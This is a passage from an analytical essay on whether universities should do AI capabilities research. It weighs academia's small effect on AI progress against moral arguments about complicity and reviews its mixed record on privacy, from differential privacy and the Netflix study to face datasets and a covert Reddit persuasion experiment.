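The previous section put the academic contribution to recent progress at about 4 percent. If all academics had stopped and nobody had replaced them, the field would have moved at 96 percent of its actual speed. Two years' progress would then have taken 24/0.96 = 25 months, a delay of one month. With the lower and higher estimates of 2 and 6 percent, the delay would have been about two weeks and six and a half weeks, respectively. If companies would have done half the missing work themselves, these delays would be about half as long.

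A university that supplies 1 percent of the academic contribution accounts for about seven hours of that month. One that supplies a seventh, the equivalent of a single method on Barnett's list, accounts for about four days. These are averages, and research is uneven. In most years a given university probably adds nothing that frontier developers would miss, but occasionally one of its doctoral students develops a method like FlashAttention. A board deciding today whether to close its AI group can't know which kind of year is coming, so the average is still a reasonable guide for an ordinary university, though it is much too low for Stanford.

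The 4 percent leaves out the people whom universities train. If one university closed its doctoral programme in AI, many of its applicants would study elsewhere, if other universities had places and supervisors for them, and its professors could move too. If the university had trained 1 percent of new specialists and three-quarters of them would have trained elsewhere, the supply would fall by a quarter of a percent. Even if progress were proportional to the number of new specialists, the loss over two years would be less than two days of progress. A company that missed one of these graduates would hire someone else, so it would lose only the difference between that graduate and the next-best candidate. That difference is small for most jobs but could be very large for a few.

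If every university stopped training AI researchers, applicants could not enrol elsewhere, and companies would have to train people themselves or recruit from physics and mathematics. Their losses could be many times the sum of the losses each university would cause by closing its programme alone.

### Whether the benefits are replaceable too

People who excuse the harm of their work by saying others would have done it anyway do not always apply that argument to the benefits. In the replies to Christiano's post, one reader argued that if others would have developed RLHF anyway, then developing it for safety reasons had achieved nothing either. The response was that "Doing things sooner and in a different way matters." That is fair, but it also applies to the harm, since a method that arrives sooner speeds up AI sooner.

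A university can likewise ask who would help set the rules for AI if it left. If another university would do the same research, it might also send an expert to the same committee to give much the same advice. Derek Parfit (1984) offers a way to think about this in *Reasons and Persons*. He imagined a hundred miners trapped by rising water, whom four people can save by standing on a platform to raise the lift. You could be one of the four, but a fifth person is ready to take your place, and you could save ten other people elsewhere on your own. Because the hundred will live either way, you should save the ten, and it would be a mistake to claim a share of the hundred lives as your achievement.

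By that test, if someone equally good would fill a university's seat on a committee, the university should send its expert to do something else. Its presence matters if the replacement would be worse. The case for taking part therefore depends on the replacement doing the research just as well but being less careful about how others use it. That may well be true of a company researcher who takes over an academic's line of work, but it is less likely to be true of a colleague at another university.

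A company that does the research in the university's place may also be less open with the results. It may find a training method a few months after the university would have published it, then keep it secret so that no other developer can use it. Withdrawal could in that case slow the field as a whole while giving one firm an advantage. Someone who mainly fears that dangerous AI will arrive too soon might accept that, but someone who mainly fears the concentration of power would not.

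Even where a university's influence is hard to replace, it matters only if it affects someone. Speeding up AI development by seven hours is worth accepting for a privacy rule that would not otherwise exist, but not for a place in a discussion that changes nothing.

### Responsibility when refusal changes little

Even if the calculations are right and one university's withdrawal makes almost no difference, it might still be wrong to take part. Philosophers argued about this in the 1970s, using a similar case.

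In *Utilitarianism For and Against*, Bernard Williams (1973) imagined a chemist named George, who has just finished his doctorate and can't find work. His health is poor, and his wife supports the family, a strain that is harming their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons, which George opposes. The older man points out that the laboratory will carry on without George, and that if he refuses, the job will go to someone without those scruples, who will probably push the research along faster.

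A utilitarian judges an act by the total good that results, and so has to tell George to accept. On that view George is as responsible for what he fails to prevent as for what he does, and it doesn't matter whether he or another chemist makes the weapons. Williams thought this left out something most people feel, that each of us is specially responsible for what we do ourselves. George's opposition to such weapons is part of what his life is about. If he set it aside whenever doing so would produce more good, he would lose his integrity, in the sense that his actions would no longer come from his own convictions. Williams concluded that George would be wrong to take the job, but he did not think integrity should always decide what to do. In a companion case, a traveller can save nineteen prisoners by shooting a twentieth, whom soldiers will otherwise kill along with the rest, and there Williams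 supposed that the utilitarian was probably right.

A university doesn't have convictions in the way George does. Its trustees, philosophers and AI researchers believe different things, and a general ban would make some of them follow scruples they don't share. Williams's argument better supports a rule that lets any researcher or student decline AI work without penalty. It could support refusal by the whole institution if the university had a settled commitment of its own, such as a charter ruling out weapons work.

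George's case also makes replacement look more certain than it usually is in research. His laboratory has one vacancy, and someone will fill it. But the number of papers on training methods isn't fixed, so a university that stops writing them doesn't create an opening for anyone else. George's case is more like a graduate turning down a job at OpenAI than a university closing a research group.

Jonathan Glover examined the excuse that "it makes no difference" in a 1975 paper, later published in Polish as *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej* (2003). He agreed with the utilitarians that consequences decide what is right, but thought the excuse was often false. In his best-known example, a hundred bandits raid a village and each takes one villager's lunch, a bowl of a hundred beans. The next week, feeling guilty, each bandit instead takes one bean from every bowl, so that no villager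 can notice what any one bandit has taken. The villagers still go hungry. Glover concluded that when acts add up to a noticeable harm, each act counts as a fraction of that harm, even if nobody could detect its effect alone. He called this the principle of divisibility.

Academic acceleration of AI seems closer to the beans example than to an election, where a vote either decides the result or changes nothing. If all academics together bring dangerous AI forward by a month, a university that supplies 1 percent of their contribution accounts for about seven hours of that, and it can't treat its share as zero.

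The principle doesn't help where someone else would do exactly the same work. For those cases Glover looked to side effects. A scientist who refuses weapons research can do something more useful, which the rival who takes the job might not have done. Refusing on principle may also slightly change what other scientists think respectable, whereas a rival who merely lost the job would do nothing to discredit weapons research. And the scientist who refuses can campaign against the research without looking like a hypocrite. Glover admitted that the balance could favour taking the job, for instance if the scientist had a large family and no other prospects, and was so obscure that nobody would notice his refusal, as they would if he were someone like Bertrand Russell.

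A famous university is more like Russell than George in this respect. If it closed its AI laboratory on grounds of safety, newspapers would report it and other universities would have to explain why they had not done the same. Glover also described spirals, in which each act makes the next more likely, as when people sell a currency because others are selling it. A first refusal that started a spiral could matter far more than the seven hours it gained directly. Glover warned, however, that people can rarely tell in advance where a spiral will begin. A later section describes how universities have refused together.

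Glover had little sympathy for refusal that served only to avoid personal guilt. He named this attitude after Alexander Solzhenitsyn, who said in his Nobel lecture that the lie might come into the world, but not through him. Glover admired the character of people who live that way, but thought that others often suffer as a result. A university that left AI research to a less careful company, and took satisfaction in no longer being involved, would be open to the same criticism.

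He also doubted that fairness obliges anyone to take part in a joint effort that will succeed without them. Someone who stays home on election day doesn't make voting harder for anyone else, whereas a man who stops helping to push a car makes the others push harder. *Making No Difference* (2021), a Pomona College lecture handout on the paper, points out that this argument assumes unfairness matters only when it burdens someone. A person who cares about fairness for its own sake could reject that assumption and so object to a university that kept publishing new methods while others held back.

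Parfit agreed with much of this but added a kind of case that neither divisibility nor side effects can explain. Two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed him. Neither gunman makes a difference, given what the other does, yet it would be absurd to say that neither acts wrongly. Parfit argued that an act that harms nobody by itself can still be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together do harm. Two universities about to publish the same training method are in a similar position. Each can truthfully say that the method will come out anyway, but it would not come out if both held it back.

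He also limited the set of people who together cause a harm to the smallest group for which the harm would not have happened if all its members had acted differently. Suppose that companies would build a catastrophic AI without academic help, but a month later. Universities would then be outside the group that causes the catastrophe, but still in the group that brings it forward. How serious their part is depends on what people could have done with that month.

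Parfit thought that people who could belong to a better-behaved group should do more than choose the best act given what everyone else is doing. They should also ask whether the others would change course together, and persuade them if possible. For a university, this could mean seeking an agreement among many universities before deciding what to do alone.

Philosophers disagree about whether an act that makes no difference can be wrong on these grounds. *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics* (2004) reports that Frank Jackson did not think it a mistake to consider only the effects of single acts. Ben Eggleston thought it was a mistake, but that Parfit's reason gave moral weight to mere participation, which Parfit had elsewhere refused to do. The article defends a reading on which such an act can be wrong even if mere participation has no moral weight.

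Parfit's treatment of small chances is easier to accept. A nuclear engineer should not ignore a one-in-a-million risk of killing a million people, especially if many components carry the same risk every day. The same reasoning applies to a seven-hour delay. Suppose that safety researchers might solve the problem anywhere from five years before dangerous AI arrives to five years after, with every date equally likely. The delay would then have about a one in 12,000 chance of letting them finish in time. If failure would kill everyone, the delay would save more than 600,000 lives on average. Shrader-Frechette (1987) argued that probabilistic risk assessment, which weights harms by their likelihood, handles supposedly imperceptible effects on large numbers of people better than Parfit's approach.

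The figure should not persuade anyone by itself, because the same arithmetic applies to the benefits. A one in 12,000 chance that a university's researchers contribute a decisive safety test or a better rule would be worth just as much. Multiplying by the world's population shows that small effects can matter, but not which effect is larger.

### What experts have advised

*Anonymous advice*, from the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, shows how much people who take the danger seriously disagree about this. The organisation asked 22 experts whether someone who wants to reduce the risk from AI should take a job that advances its capabilities, and eleven answered. It had picked people it knew held a range of views, so the number on each side does not measure opinion in the field.

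Three of them firmly opposed capabilities work, with narrow exceptions. Expert 3 thought that its main effect was to hasten the destruction of everything, and that this outweighed any knowledge or influence a researcher might gain. Time matters, the expert argued, even if advanced AI would make safety research easier. If a problem takes twenty years to solve without AGI and ten years with it, but humanity will survive only five years after AGI arrives, work on the problem has to begin well before AGI, and faster AI progress leaves less time for it. Expert 9 argued that a few top researchers account for a large part of all progress, so the most talented people have the most reason to stay away. If that is right, averages like the ones above understate what the best universities contribute.

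Expert 10, one of the more permissive experts, thought that one engineer or researcher usually makes little difference to the speed of progress, and that the skills and influence gained could easily be worth more. Expert 8 estimated that one more person adds about one part in 6,000, because about 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2021. Even if those authors had produced all the world's progress in AI, each would on average have accounted for about an hour and a half of progress a year. Expert 8 thought the benefits of joining the field were much larger than this, but did not divide them by the number of other people trying to influence it. The expert also warned that this reasoning doesn't apply to large actors such as major labs and funders. A single professor is not a large actor, but a national research council is, and a large university with hundreds of AI researchers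 falls somewhere in between.

Several others thought it depended on the job. Expert 1 expected the skills junior staff gained to outweigh the harm they added, but advised against roles such as raising money for an AI lab, unless one really trusted the lab. Expert 4 thought the considerations for and against were about equally strong, and worried most that people would change their minds without a good reason after befriending AI researchers and coming to admire the systems. Expert 11 cared mainly about whether the work helped the leading companies trust one another, since they might then agree to restrain more reckless developers.

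All of this was advice to individuals choosing jobs. Unlike most employers, a university publishes its research, and some of the experts thought that made it worse. Expert 5 wrote, "Closed is cooperating. Open is defecting," and would accept AI jobs only at companies that keep their research private and don't push the edge of capabilities. A university could hardly keep its research private, because publishing is central to what a university does.

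Expert 6 thought that most academic machine learning does not address the main obstacles to AGI, and that students should choose the projects that teach them most. The expert advised care with work that makes it more efficient to train large models with an understanding of the world, such as better designs, better optimisers and less precise arithmetic. Several of the academic methods on Barnett's list are of that kind. A university that followed this advice would continue most of its AI research, but would think carefully before publishing the code for a new method like FlashAttention.

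## What academics have done for privacy in AI, and against it

Supporters of taking part promise better privacy rules, among other gains, in return for the hours or days by which universities speed AI up. Academics already have a long and mixed record on privacy. Some helped write the strictest definition of it now in use, while others filmed students crossing a campus and put the footage online for anyone to train AI on.

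### Differential privacy

Removing names from a database and publishing only totals both protect people less than they seem to. If a company announces its wage bill the day before and the day after one person leaves, anyone can work out what that person earned. The computer scientists Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim showed more generally that someone who can ask for enough totals, and gets sufficiently accurate answers, can rebuild almost the whole database.

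In 2006 Dwork, McSherry and colleagues, in *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis*, worked out how much random error, or noise, an answer needs to prevent this. Cynthia Dwork and Frank McSherry were at Microsoft Research, Nissim was at Ben-Gurion University and Adam Smith was at the Weizmann Institute, so academia can claim about half the credit. Their condition, now known as differential privacy, usually takes this form:

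Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

M is the partly random procedure that turns a database into a published answer. D is a database, and D′ is the same database with one person's record changed. S is any set of answers that M might give, such as "more than 200". Pr is the probability of getting one of those answers, counting only the randomness inside M. The number ε (epsilon) sets how far the probabilities for D and D′ may differ. If ε is 0.1, e^ε is about 1.105, so changing one record can make any result at most 10.5 percent more likely. If ε is 0, the answer is worthless because no one's record affects it.

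Randomized response, a survey technique from the 1960s, meets the condition. Suppose a researcher wants to know how many of 1,000 students cheated in an exam. Each student tosses a coin in private. On heads, the student answers truthfully. On tails, the student tosses again and says "yes" for heads and "no" for tails, whatever the truth. A student who cheated says yes with probability 3/4, and one who didn't says yes with probability 1/4. The ratio is 3, so ε is ln 3, or about 1.1.

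A single yes is therefore weak evidence that a student cheated. If 200 of the students cheated, a student's yes raises the chance that she did from 20 to 43 percent. The researcher can still estimate the total by doubling the number of yeses and subtracting 500. Here he should expect 150 yeses from the students who cheated and 200 from the rest, which would give an estimate of 200. His estimate will typically be off by about 27 students.

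Dwork and colleagues needed much less noise because they assumed that someone trustworthy holds the true answers. That person works out the real count and adds one random number, drawn from a distribution with scale Δ/ε, where Δ is the most that one record can change the answer (1 for a count). With ε at 1.1, the typical error falls from 27 students to about 1.3, and would stay there even with a million students. An error of that size could badly distort a figure for a hamlet, though it hardly affects one for a city.

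Differential privacy limits the added risk that a person runs by being included in a database. It doesn't stop others from drawing conclusions about that person. If a database shows that smokers get more heart disease, an insurer can guess that a particular smoker is at risk, whether or not his record is in it. A stronger guarantee would be that nobody can learn anything about a person from a database that they couldn't have learned without it. Dwork proved in *Differential Privacy* that this is impossible in general, and proposed the weaker guarantee instead.

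That risk grows as people ask more questions. If the researcher repeats the cheating survey with fresh coin tosses, the ratio rises from 3 to 9. Dwork and colleagues therefore compared ε to a budget, with each question using part of it. They didn't say how large the budget should be, and described ε as "a parameter chosen by policy".

### The attack on Netflix's data

The definition could protect people only if organisations with data adopted it, and they had little reason to while they believed that removing names was enough. Arvind Narayanan, who later co-wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, and Vitaly Shmatikov did much to discredit that belief while at the University of Texas at Austin. In October 2006 Netflix published about 100 million film ratings by some 480,000 subscribers, with numbers in place of their names, as part of a contest to improve its recommendations.

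Narayanan and Shmatikov wrote a program that took a few facts about someone's viewing and scored how well each record in the Netflix data matched them. Obscure films counted for more, since few people rate them. The program accepted the best match only if it beat the runner-up by a clear margin. Eight ratings were enough to single out 99 percent of the records, even if two of the eight were wrong and the dates were up to two weeks out. They then collected ratings that about 50 people had posted publicly on the Internet Movie Database, and identified two of them in the Netflix data with near certainty. Anyone who repeated the match could see the ratings those two had not made public, which might hint at their politics or sexuality.

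After subscribers sued Netflix in 2009 and the Federal Trade Commission raised concerns, the company cancelled a planned second contest in 2010. Neither researcher had helped build the recommendation system. They changed the company's behaviour by using data that anyone could download to show that its assurance of anonymity was false. The episode also gave companies a reason to share less data with researchers, including those who would have used it well.

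### Adoption and retreat at the Census Bureau

Dwork and Smith recall in *Differential Privacy for Statistics* (2009) that when work on differential privacy began in the summer of 2002, they pictured the US Census Bureau as the holder of the data. The bureau's purpose is to publish statistics about people, but federal law requires it to keep their answers confidential. In 2008 the bureau used differential privacy in OnTheMap, an online map of where people live and work, which it had developed with researchers at Cornell University.

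The bureau later tested the privacy of its 2010 census data. Its staff used the published tables to reconstruct a record for every resident, and got 46 percent of the records exactly right. By matching the records with commercial data, they correctly identified about 52 million people. The bureau announced in December 2018 that it would use differential privacy for the 2020 census. Columbia Gorge News cites that date in reply to critics who blame the Biden administration for the decision.

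Academics were also among the strongest opponents. Demographers and political scientists complained that the noise would distort the figures for small places and make it harder to draw fair voting districts. The bureau raised ε from 12.2 in its trial data of April 2021 to 19.61 in the final figures for redistricting. An ε of 19.61 provides almost no formal guarantee of privacy, because e^19.61 is more than 300 million. That bound describes the worst case across all the tables together, and a real attacker might learn far less.

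Companies adopted differential privacy too. Google started collecting statistics from its Chrome browser through a form of randomized response in 2014, and Apple followed in 2016 with data on typing and emoji. Apple didn't publish its ε, but researchers at the University of Southern California and elsewhere reverse-engineered its software and calculated that it allowed an ε of up to 16 a day, which Apple disputed. A company can truthfully advertise differential privacy at almost any value of ε, so researchers helped users as much by checking Apple's value as by developing the method.

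The Census Bureau had a similar problem. According to *Accuracy, Access, and Confidentiality* (Hart, 2026), its staff long presented the choice of ε as a technical matter, when it was a decision about how much disclosure risk to accept. Hart runs the Data Foundation, a non-profit concerned with public data. Dwork and colleagues had called the choice of ε a policy decision in 2006, but few people outside the field would have known there was a choice to make.

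In June 2026, the Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* banned noise from everything the Census Bureau publishes. Statisticians must now protect people's privacy by coarsening figures, such as by rounding or grouping them, and may withhold figures only as a last resort. The ban followed a political campaign in which Senator Jim Banks claimed that the noise gave Democrats extra seats in Congress, although the bureau adds none to the state totals that decide how many seats each state gets. *How a Baseless, Right-Wing Social Media Panic Led to Dramatic Changes*, from Talking Points Memo, quotes Steven Ruggles, a University of Minnesota demographer who had been a leading critic of the method. He expected dropping the noise to have no political effect.

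Users of the data expect it to have other effects. The Association of Public Data Users (APDU, 2026) argues in *Explaining Department Administrative Order* that rounding often leaves figures less accurate than modern methods do, and that data on small communities may disappear. It points out that 33 counties in Kansas have fewer than 4,000 people each. Hart heard the bureau's leaders reply that users can at least see where the bureau has coarsened or withheld a figure, but can't see where it has added noise. They also promised not to discontinue any product. In 2026, however, the yearly results of the American Community Survey, the bureau's most detailed regular survey, came out six weeks late. In November the next set still had no release date, according to Talking Points Memo's *A Critical Census Bureau Survey Is in Limbo*. The programme behind OnTheMap will keep its noise for now, because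 about a dozen states require it in their agreements to supply data.

Nobody had found a flaw in the mathematics. Academics had given the bureau a good method, but they could not make a later government keep it.

### Private training of language models

Language models can memorise passages of their training text and repeat them, including personal details. In 2016, Google researchers described a way to apply differential privacy to training. At each step, the developer calculates how each example would change the model's parameters, scales down any change above a fixed size, sums the results and adds random noise to the total. The cap limits how much any one example can influence the model, and the noise hides the influence that remains.

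In *VaultGemma*, Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025) used a version of this to train a Google model with one billion parameters from scratch. They set ε at 2 and added about one in ten billion to the right-hand side of the inequality. When they gave the model the openings of about a million passages from its training data, they could not detect any that it had memorised. Every Gemma model that Google had trained in the ordinary way had memorised some.

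VaultGemma performs about as well as ordinary models from five years earlier. It scored 11 percent on a trivia test, compared with 40 percent for an ordinary Google model of similar size and 6 percent for GPT-2. Training it also took a lot of computation for a model its size. Noise does less damage when the developer averages it over more examples, so each of the 100,000 training steps used about 518,000 passages. The total was roughly 53 trillion tokens, counting repeats.

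The guarantee also covers less than it appears to, because it applies to each passage of 1,024 tokens rather than to each person. If somebody's address appears in two passages, the limit on how much the address can affect the result rises from a factor of about 7 (e²) to about 55 (e⁴), and with ten passages it rises to about 485 million (e²⁰).

Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, found that training with differential privacy makes models state more falsehoods. They fine-tuned an older open model, GPT-J, on Wikipedia articles, including some about AI products that appeared after its original training. Then they asked it to write articles on those products and checked each claim. Without differential privacy, 38 percent of the claims were correct. This fell to 34 percent with ε at 16 and 32 percent with ε at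 8, where privacy is stronger. The 32 percent result was slightly worse than before the fine-tuning. The drop from 38 to 34 percent could be chance, but results on science articles pointed the same way.

When a private model had failed to learn a rare fact, it often invented something instead of leaving the fact out. Ramesh and colleagues found that the noise added for privacy spreads the model's predictions more evenly over possible next words, which makes wrong words more likely. A hospital that wants to protect patients' records could therefore get a model that makes more mistakes about them.

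*Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice* (Sinha, 2026), a Google talk to privacy engineers, promoted private training mainly for fine-tuning models on a company's own data. This is cheaper than training privately from scratch, but Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues had warned that it does not protect people whose details the model memorised before fine-tuning. When Ramesh and colleagues studied models trained privately from the start, they tested VaultGemma, which is far smaller than any frontier model. The strongest form of the academic standard has therefore not yet been shown to work on the systems that most people use.

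### Apertus

Apertus is a pair of language models that the Swiss universities ETH Zurich and EPFL released in September 2025 with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. The larger has 70 billion parameters. In *Apertus*, Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) set out to show that universities could train a capable model while respecting the wishes of website owners. They published the weights, the code and the means of reconstructing the training data so that anyone can check how they did it.

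Websites use a file called robots.txt to tell automated visitors which pages they may copy. Developers who obey the file usually check it only when they collect a page. A newspaper that blocked AI companies in 2024 therefore gets no protection for articles copied in 2019. The Apertus team checked the January 2025 robots.txt files of the million English-language domains and the million non-English domains that supplied the most text. If a site refused AI crawlers by then, the team deleted its pages from the whole collection, back to 2013. This removed about 8 percent of the English text and 4 percent of the non-English text.

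They also searched for email addresses, internet addresses and bank account numbers, and replaced them with markers. They left code and mathematical text alone because the search produced too many false alarms there. The method can find only information in a standard format, so it misses a sentence that names a person and describes her illness.

To limit memorisation, the team used a technique called Goldfish loss. A model ordinarily learns by predicting every token in a passage. Goldfish loss leaves some tokens out of the scoring, about 2 percent in this case, so the model never learns them. A formula based on the preceding words selects these tokens, so every exact copy of the passage has the same gaps, and repetition doesn't fill them. To test this, the team planted passages from old books in the training data, and the model did not reproduce them even when they appeared 128 times. Copies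 with small differences are harder to deal with, because a changed word can move the gaps.

These measures seem to reduce performance only slightly. Researchers at the same universities had trained smaller models with and without the sites that opted out, and found almost no difference in general knowledge, but the models did worse on biomedical questions when the major scientific publishers were left out. Hernández-Cano and colleagues report that Goldfish loss preserved performance, and that Apertus matched or beat some open-weight models of similar size on tests in many languages. Comparing Apertus with frontier models would not isolate the effect of these measures, since its small budget and many other choices also affect its performance.

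European law already favours part of what Apertus does. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required companies that provide general-purpose models to have a policy for honouring opt-outs, as Kochetkov (2025) explains in *Who Owns the Knowledge?*. They must also publish a summary of their training data, although models already on the market by then have until August 2027 and companies may describe private datasets in general terms. The summaries won't necessarily show whether a company applied opt-outs to data it had already collected. By late 2026 it was therefore hard for outsiders to tell whether any company had copied Apertus's retroactive filter. Apertus has made it harder to argue that honouring opt-outs would ruin a model, but there is no clear evidence yet that it has changed what companies do.

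### Faces collected without consent

Universities also built some of the datasets used to train computers to recognise and follow people. The University of Washington's MegaFace grew to 4.7 million photographs of about 672,000 people, which researchers took from the photo-sharing site Flickr. Many of the photographers had chosen licences that let others reuse their pictures, but the people in the pictures, some of them children, had not agreed to be included.

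Researchers at Duke University filmed more than 2,700 people on campus with eight cameras in 2014 to study how software can track someone from one camera to the next. They released the footage as Duke MTMC. In the same year, researchers connected with Stanford took nearly 12,000 images from a webcam in a San Francisco café called Brainwash. They named the dataset after the café and used the images to train software to find heads in a crowd.

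The artist Adam Harvey and the programmer Jules LaPlace traced who had used such collections, and newspapers took up the story in 2019. Researchers at China's National University of Defense Technology had used Brainwash, as had the Chinese surveillance company Megvii. MegaFace had been downloaded thousands of times, including by Megvii, the US defence contractor Northrop Grumman and the CIA's investment arm. Duke and Stanford withdrew their datasets in June 2019, and the University of Washington withdrew MegaFace the next year.

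Duke's ethics board had approved a plan to film indoors and share the footage only with researchers who asked. Carlo Tomasi, the professor in charge, instead filmed outdoors and put the data on a public website. He apologised when this came out.

By then other people had copies. In 2021, Kenny Peng, Arunesh Mathur and Narayanan, who had moved to Princeton, examined nearly 1,000 papers that cited three face and person datasets, including Duke's. They found that researchers kept using withdrawn data, often through modified versions that others had posted under new names.

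Microsoft also withdrew a dataset of about ten million photographs of celebrities and other people in 2019, for much the same reasons. Without the academic datasets, companies would probably have collected photographs of faces themselves, as several did. Smaller firms and foreign agencies, which were among the users that caused most concern, would have found this harder.

### Computer vision and surveillance patents

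Pratyusha Ria Kalluri, Abeba Birhane and colleagues tested whether the datasets were a few bad cases in a field that mostly does other things. For *Computer-vision research powers surveillance technology*, published in Nature in 2025, they collected more than 19,000 papers from a leading conference on computer vision, the study of how machines interpret images, and more than 23,000 patents that cited them.

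Kalluri and colleagues closely read a random sample of 100 papers and 100 patents. According to Nature Asia, 90 percent of the papers and 86 percent of the patents extracted data about people. Many of the papers referred to people as "objects", which made the work sound less like surveillance than it was. Irish Tech News reported that the number of papers linked to surveillance patents had risen fivefold. In an earlier version of the study (2023), Kalluri and colleagues counted more than 11,000 surveillance patents that drew on the research. At 74 percent of the institutions whose papers led to patents, most of those papers were cited in surveillance patents. They named elite universities and large technology companies as the main producers of such papers.

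These figures are strong evidence that surveillance is an ordinary use of the field's work, but weaker evidence of harm. Driverless cars have to detect pedestrians, for example, and research on how to do that involves extracting data about people. Companies may also patent things they never sell, or cite papers they could have managed without. The study doesn't show how much surveillance there would have been if universities had refused the work, which is what matters in deciding whether they should withdraw. But it is evidence against the idea that having academics in a field is enough to steer it towards privacy, since they were there throughout and a large share of their work went into surveillance.

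### The Reddit experiment

Between late 2024 and early 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The accounts posted 1,783 comments over four months, according to The Decoder. 404 Media found accounts posing as a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter.

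The researchers assigned each post to one of three treatments. In one, the model received only the post. In another, it also received the author's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation, which a second model had guessed from the author's past comments. In the third, they used a model trained on comments that had persuaded people on the forum. A researcher checked every comment before it was posted. The team reported that its comments changed people's minds three to six times as often as those of human users.

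The university told The Washington Post (2025) that a faculty ethics committee had reviewed the project in 2024. It told 404 Media that the committee had warned the researchers the study would be "exceptionally challenging" and recommended changes, but that this advice was not legally binding (*Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*). The forum's moderators said the committee had reviewed arguments based on people's values, and that the team switched to personalised arguments without returning to the committee.

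Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reported that the university at first defended its approval and gave the principal investigator a warning. Reddit banned the accounts and threatened legal action. The researchers then decided not to publish, and the university promised stricter reviews in which it would consult online communities beforehand, according to Live Science.

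The researchers argued that people need to know how well AI can manipulate them, and that platforms could use the results to defend themselves. That aim was reasonable, but they could have pursued it without deceiving anyone. OpenAI had already tested its models' persuasiveness on posts from the same forum by showing the replies to paid raters instead of posting them. In this case the company was more careful than the university, whereas the argument for university involvement depends on the opposite being true.

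### What separated the good cases from the bad

The Duke and Zurich projects both had prior review, so review alone doesn't explain why some of these projects went better than others. At Duke, the researchers departed from the approved plan and nobody noticed for years. At Zurich, they could legally ignore the committee's advice. Review might have prevented either case if the reviewers had been able to stop the study and had checked on it later. Conferences and funders now run ethics reviews too, but these would have the same weakness if they ended at approval.

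Consent is a better but imperfect test of whether research respects privacy. Nobody in the face datasets or on the Reddit forum had agreed to take part, but Netflix's subscribers hadn't agreed to Narayanan and Shmatikov's study either. That study is easier to defend because the two researchers gathered no new private records, did not publish the names of the people they found, and exposed a danger that already existed. Apertus's developers also rely on a weak kind of consent. They treat a site without a robots.txt file as willing, but the site's owner controls that file, so someone whose divorce was reported in a local newspaper has no say.

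Projects also differed in how much harm their results could do in the wrong hands. Differential privacy is a formula, and a police force that misuses it does little harm beyond claiming more protection than it gives. The same police force can use a face dataset as soon as it is released, and its makers can't recall it. Apertus has a mild version of this recall problem. If a newspaper blocks AI crawlers next year, the team can leave its articles out of the next model, but people will still have copies of the old one.

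Whether a privacy norm spread depended most on whether an outside body wanted privacy. The Census Bureau had a legal duty to protect it and a use for the mathematics, and Netflix had subscribers who could sue. Surveillance companies wanted more images of faces, so they had no reason to object when universities supplied them. This dependence on outside bodies also makes academic influence fragile, as the Commerce Department's order showed.

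These examples give little support to the idea that universities must help build advanced AI to improve its privacy rules. Two of the researchers who defined differential privacy were academics working on statistics, and the Netflix attack needed only a public dataset and a good idea. A university that had given up capabilities research could have hosted both projects. Apertus did require a supercomputer, but its effect on companies is still uncertain. VaultGemma is a better argument for building. Somebody had to train a real language model to find out how much performance it loses in practice by meeting the 2006 definition of differential privacy, and a Google team did it using 2,048 of the company's own chips.

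## Whether building AI gives academics a say in its ethical and safety rules

Privacy may be a special case. A mathematician can define a privacy guarantee without training a model, but a rule about which models are safe to release might need the judgement of people who make them. Supporters of university involvement usually have influence over these broader rules in mind. Ruff (2026), in *From Campus to Community Part 3*, argues that the norms for AI are still largely unwritten and that "whoever shows up" will write them. Nithya Ruff chairs the board of the Linux Foundation, which hosts open-source software projects. Her examples are debates over who should audit AI systems and how much a developer must publish before calling a model open.

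Academics can influence such rules in at least four ways, and only one of them clearly requires building AI.

- Writing the first working practice. Whoever makes a new kind of system has to decide what data goes into it and who may have a copy, and later developers may follow suit. Apertus, with its retroactive opt-outs, was an attempt at this. It requires building.
- Controlling publication and grants. A conference can turn down a paper and a funder can hold back money. The people who decide need to understand the work, though conferences tend to pick organisers who have published in the field.
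- Training the next cohort. A lecturer can teach students how AI causes harm without ever having trained a large model. Whether this changes what they do later is unclear. Communications of the ACM's *Artificial Intelligence, Social Responsibility, and the Roles of the University*, an opinion article, notes that there is little research on teaching computing ethics and no consensus on what students should learn from it.
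- Giving expert advice. Governments and regulators consult academics on policy and hire them to help with audits. This takes understanding, and also independence. Ruff's main argument for universities is that nobody has reason to trust a grade that a company gives its own product. That is a good reason for academics to know AI well, but a professor who builds it jointly with a company may lose some of the independence that made her advice worth having.

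### Recombinant DNA, 1974 to 1976

The best-known case of scientists writing safety rules for their own field comes from genetics. Paul Berg at Stanford planned to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents, into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. He postponed the experiment after Robert Pollack, a cancer researcher at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, telephoned him in 1971 to object. By 1973 Stanley Cohen, also at Stanford, and Herbert Boyer at the University of California, San Francisco, could join DNA from different organisms and copy it inside bacteria.

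In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues, including Cohen and Boyer, published a letter in *Science* asking researchers everywhere to hold off on giving bacteria new toxin genes or new resistance to antibiotics, and on adding DNA from animal viruses. They also asked the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) to draw up guidelines, and proposed an international meeting. As far as anyone knows, researchers kept to the moratorium.

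The meeting took place in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. About 150 people came, mostly molecular biologists, with a few lawyers and a group of journalists. They agreed to lift the pause for most experiments and replace it with precautions that grew stricter with the estimated risk. Low-risk experiments could go ahead in an ordinary laboratory. Riskier ones needed sealed rooms, or bacteria weakened so that they would die outside the laboratory. They still ruled out some work, such as copying genes from the most dangerous pathogens. The organisers had kept biological weapons and the genetic alteration of people off the agenda.

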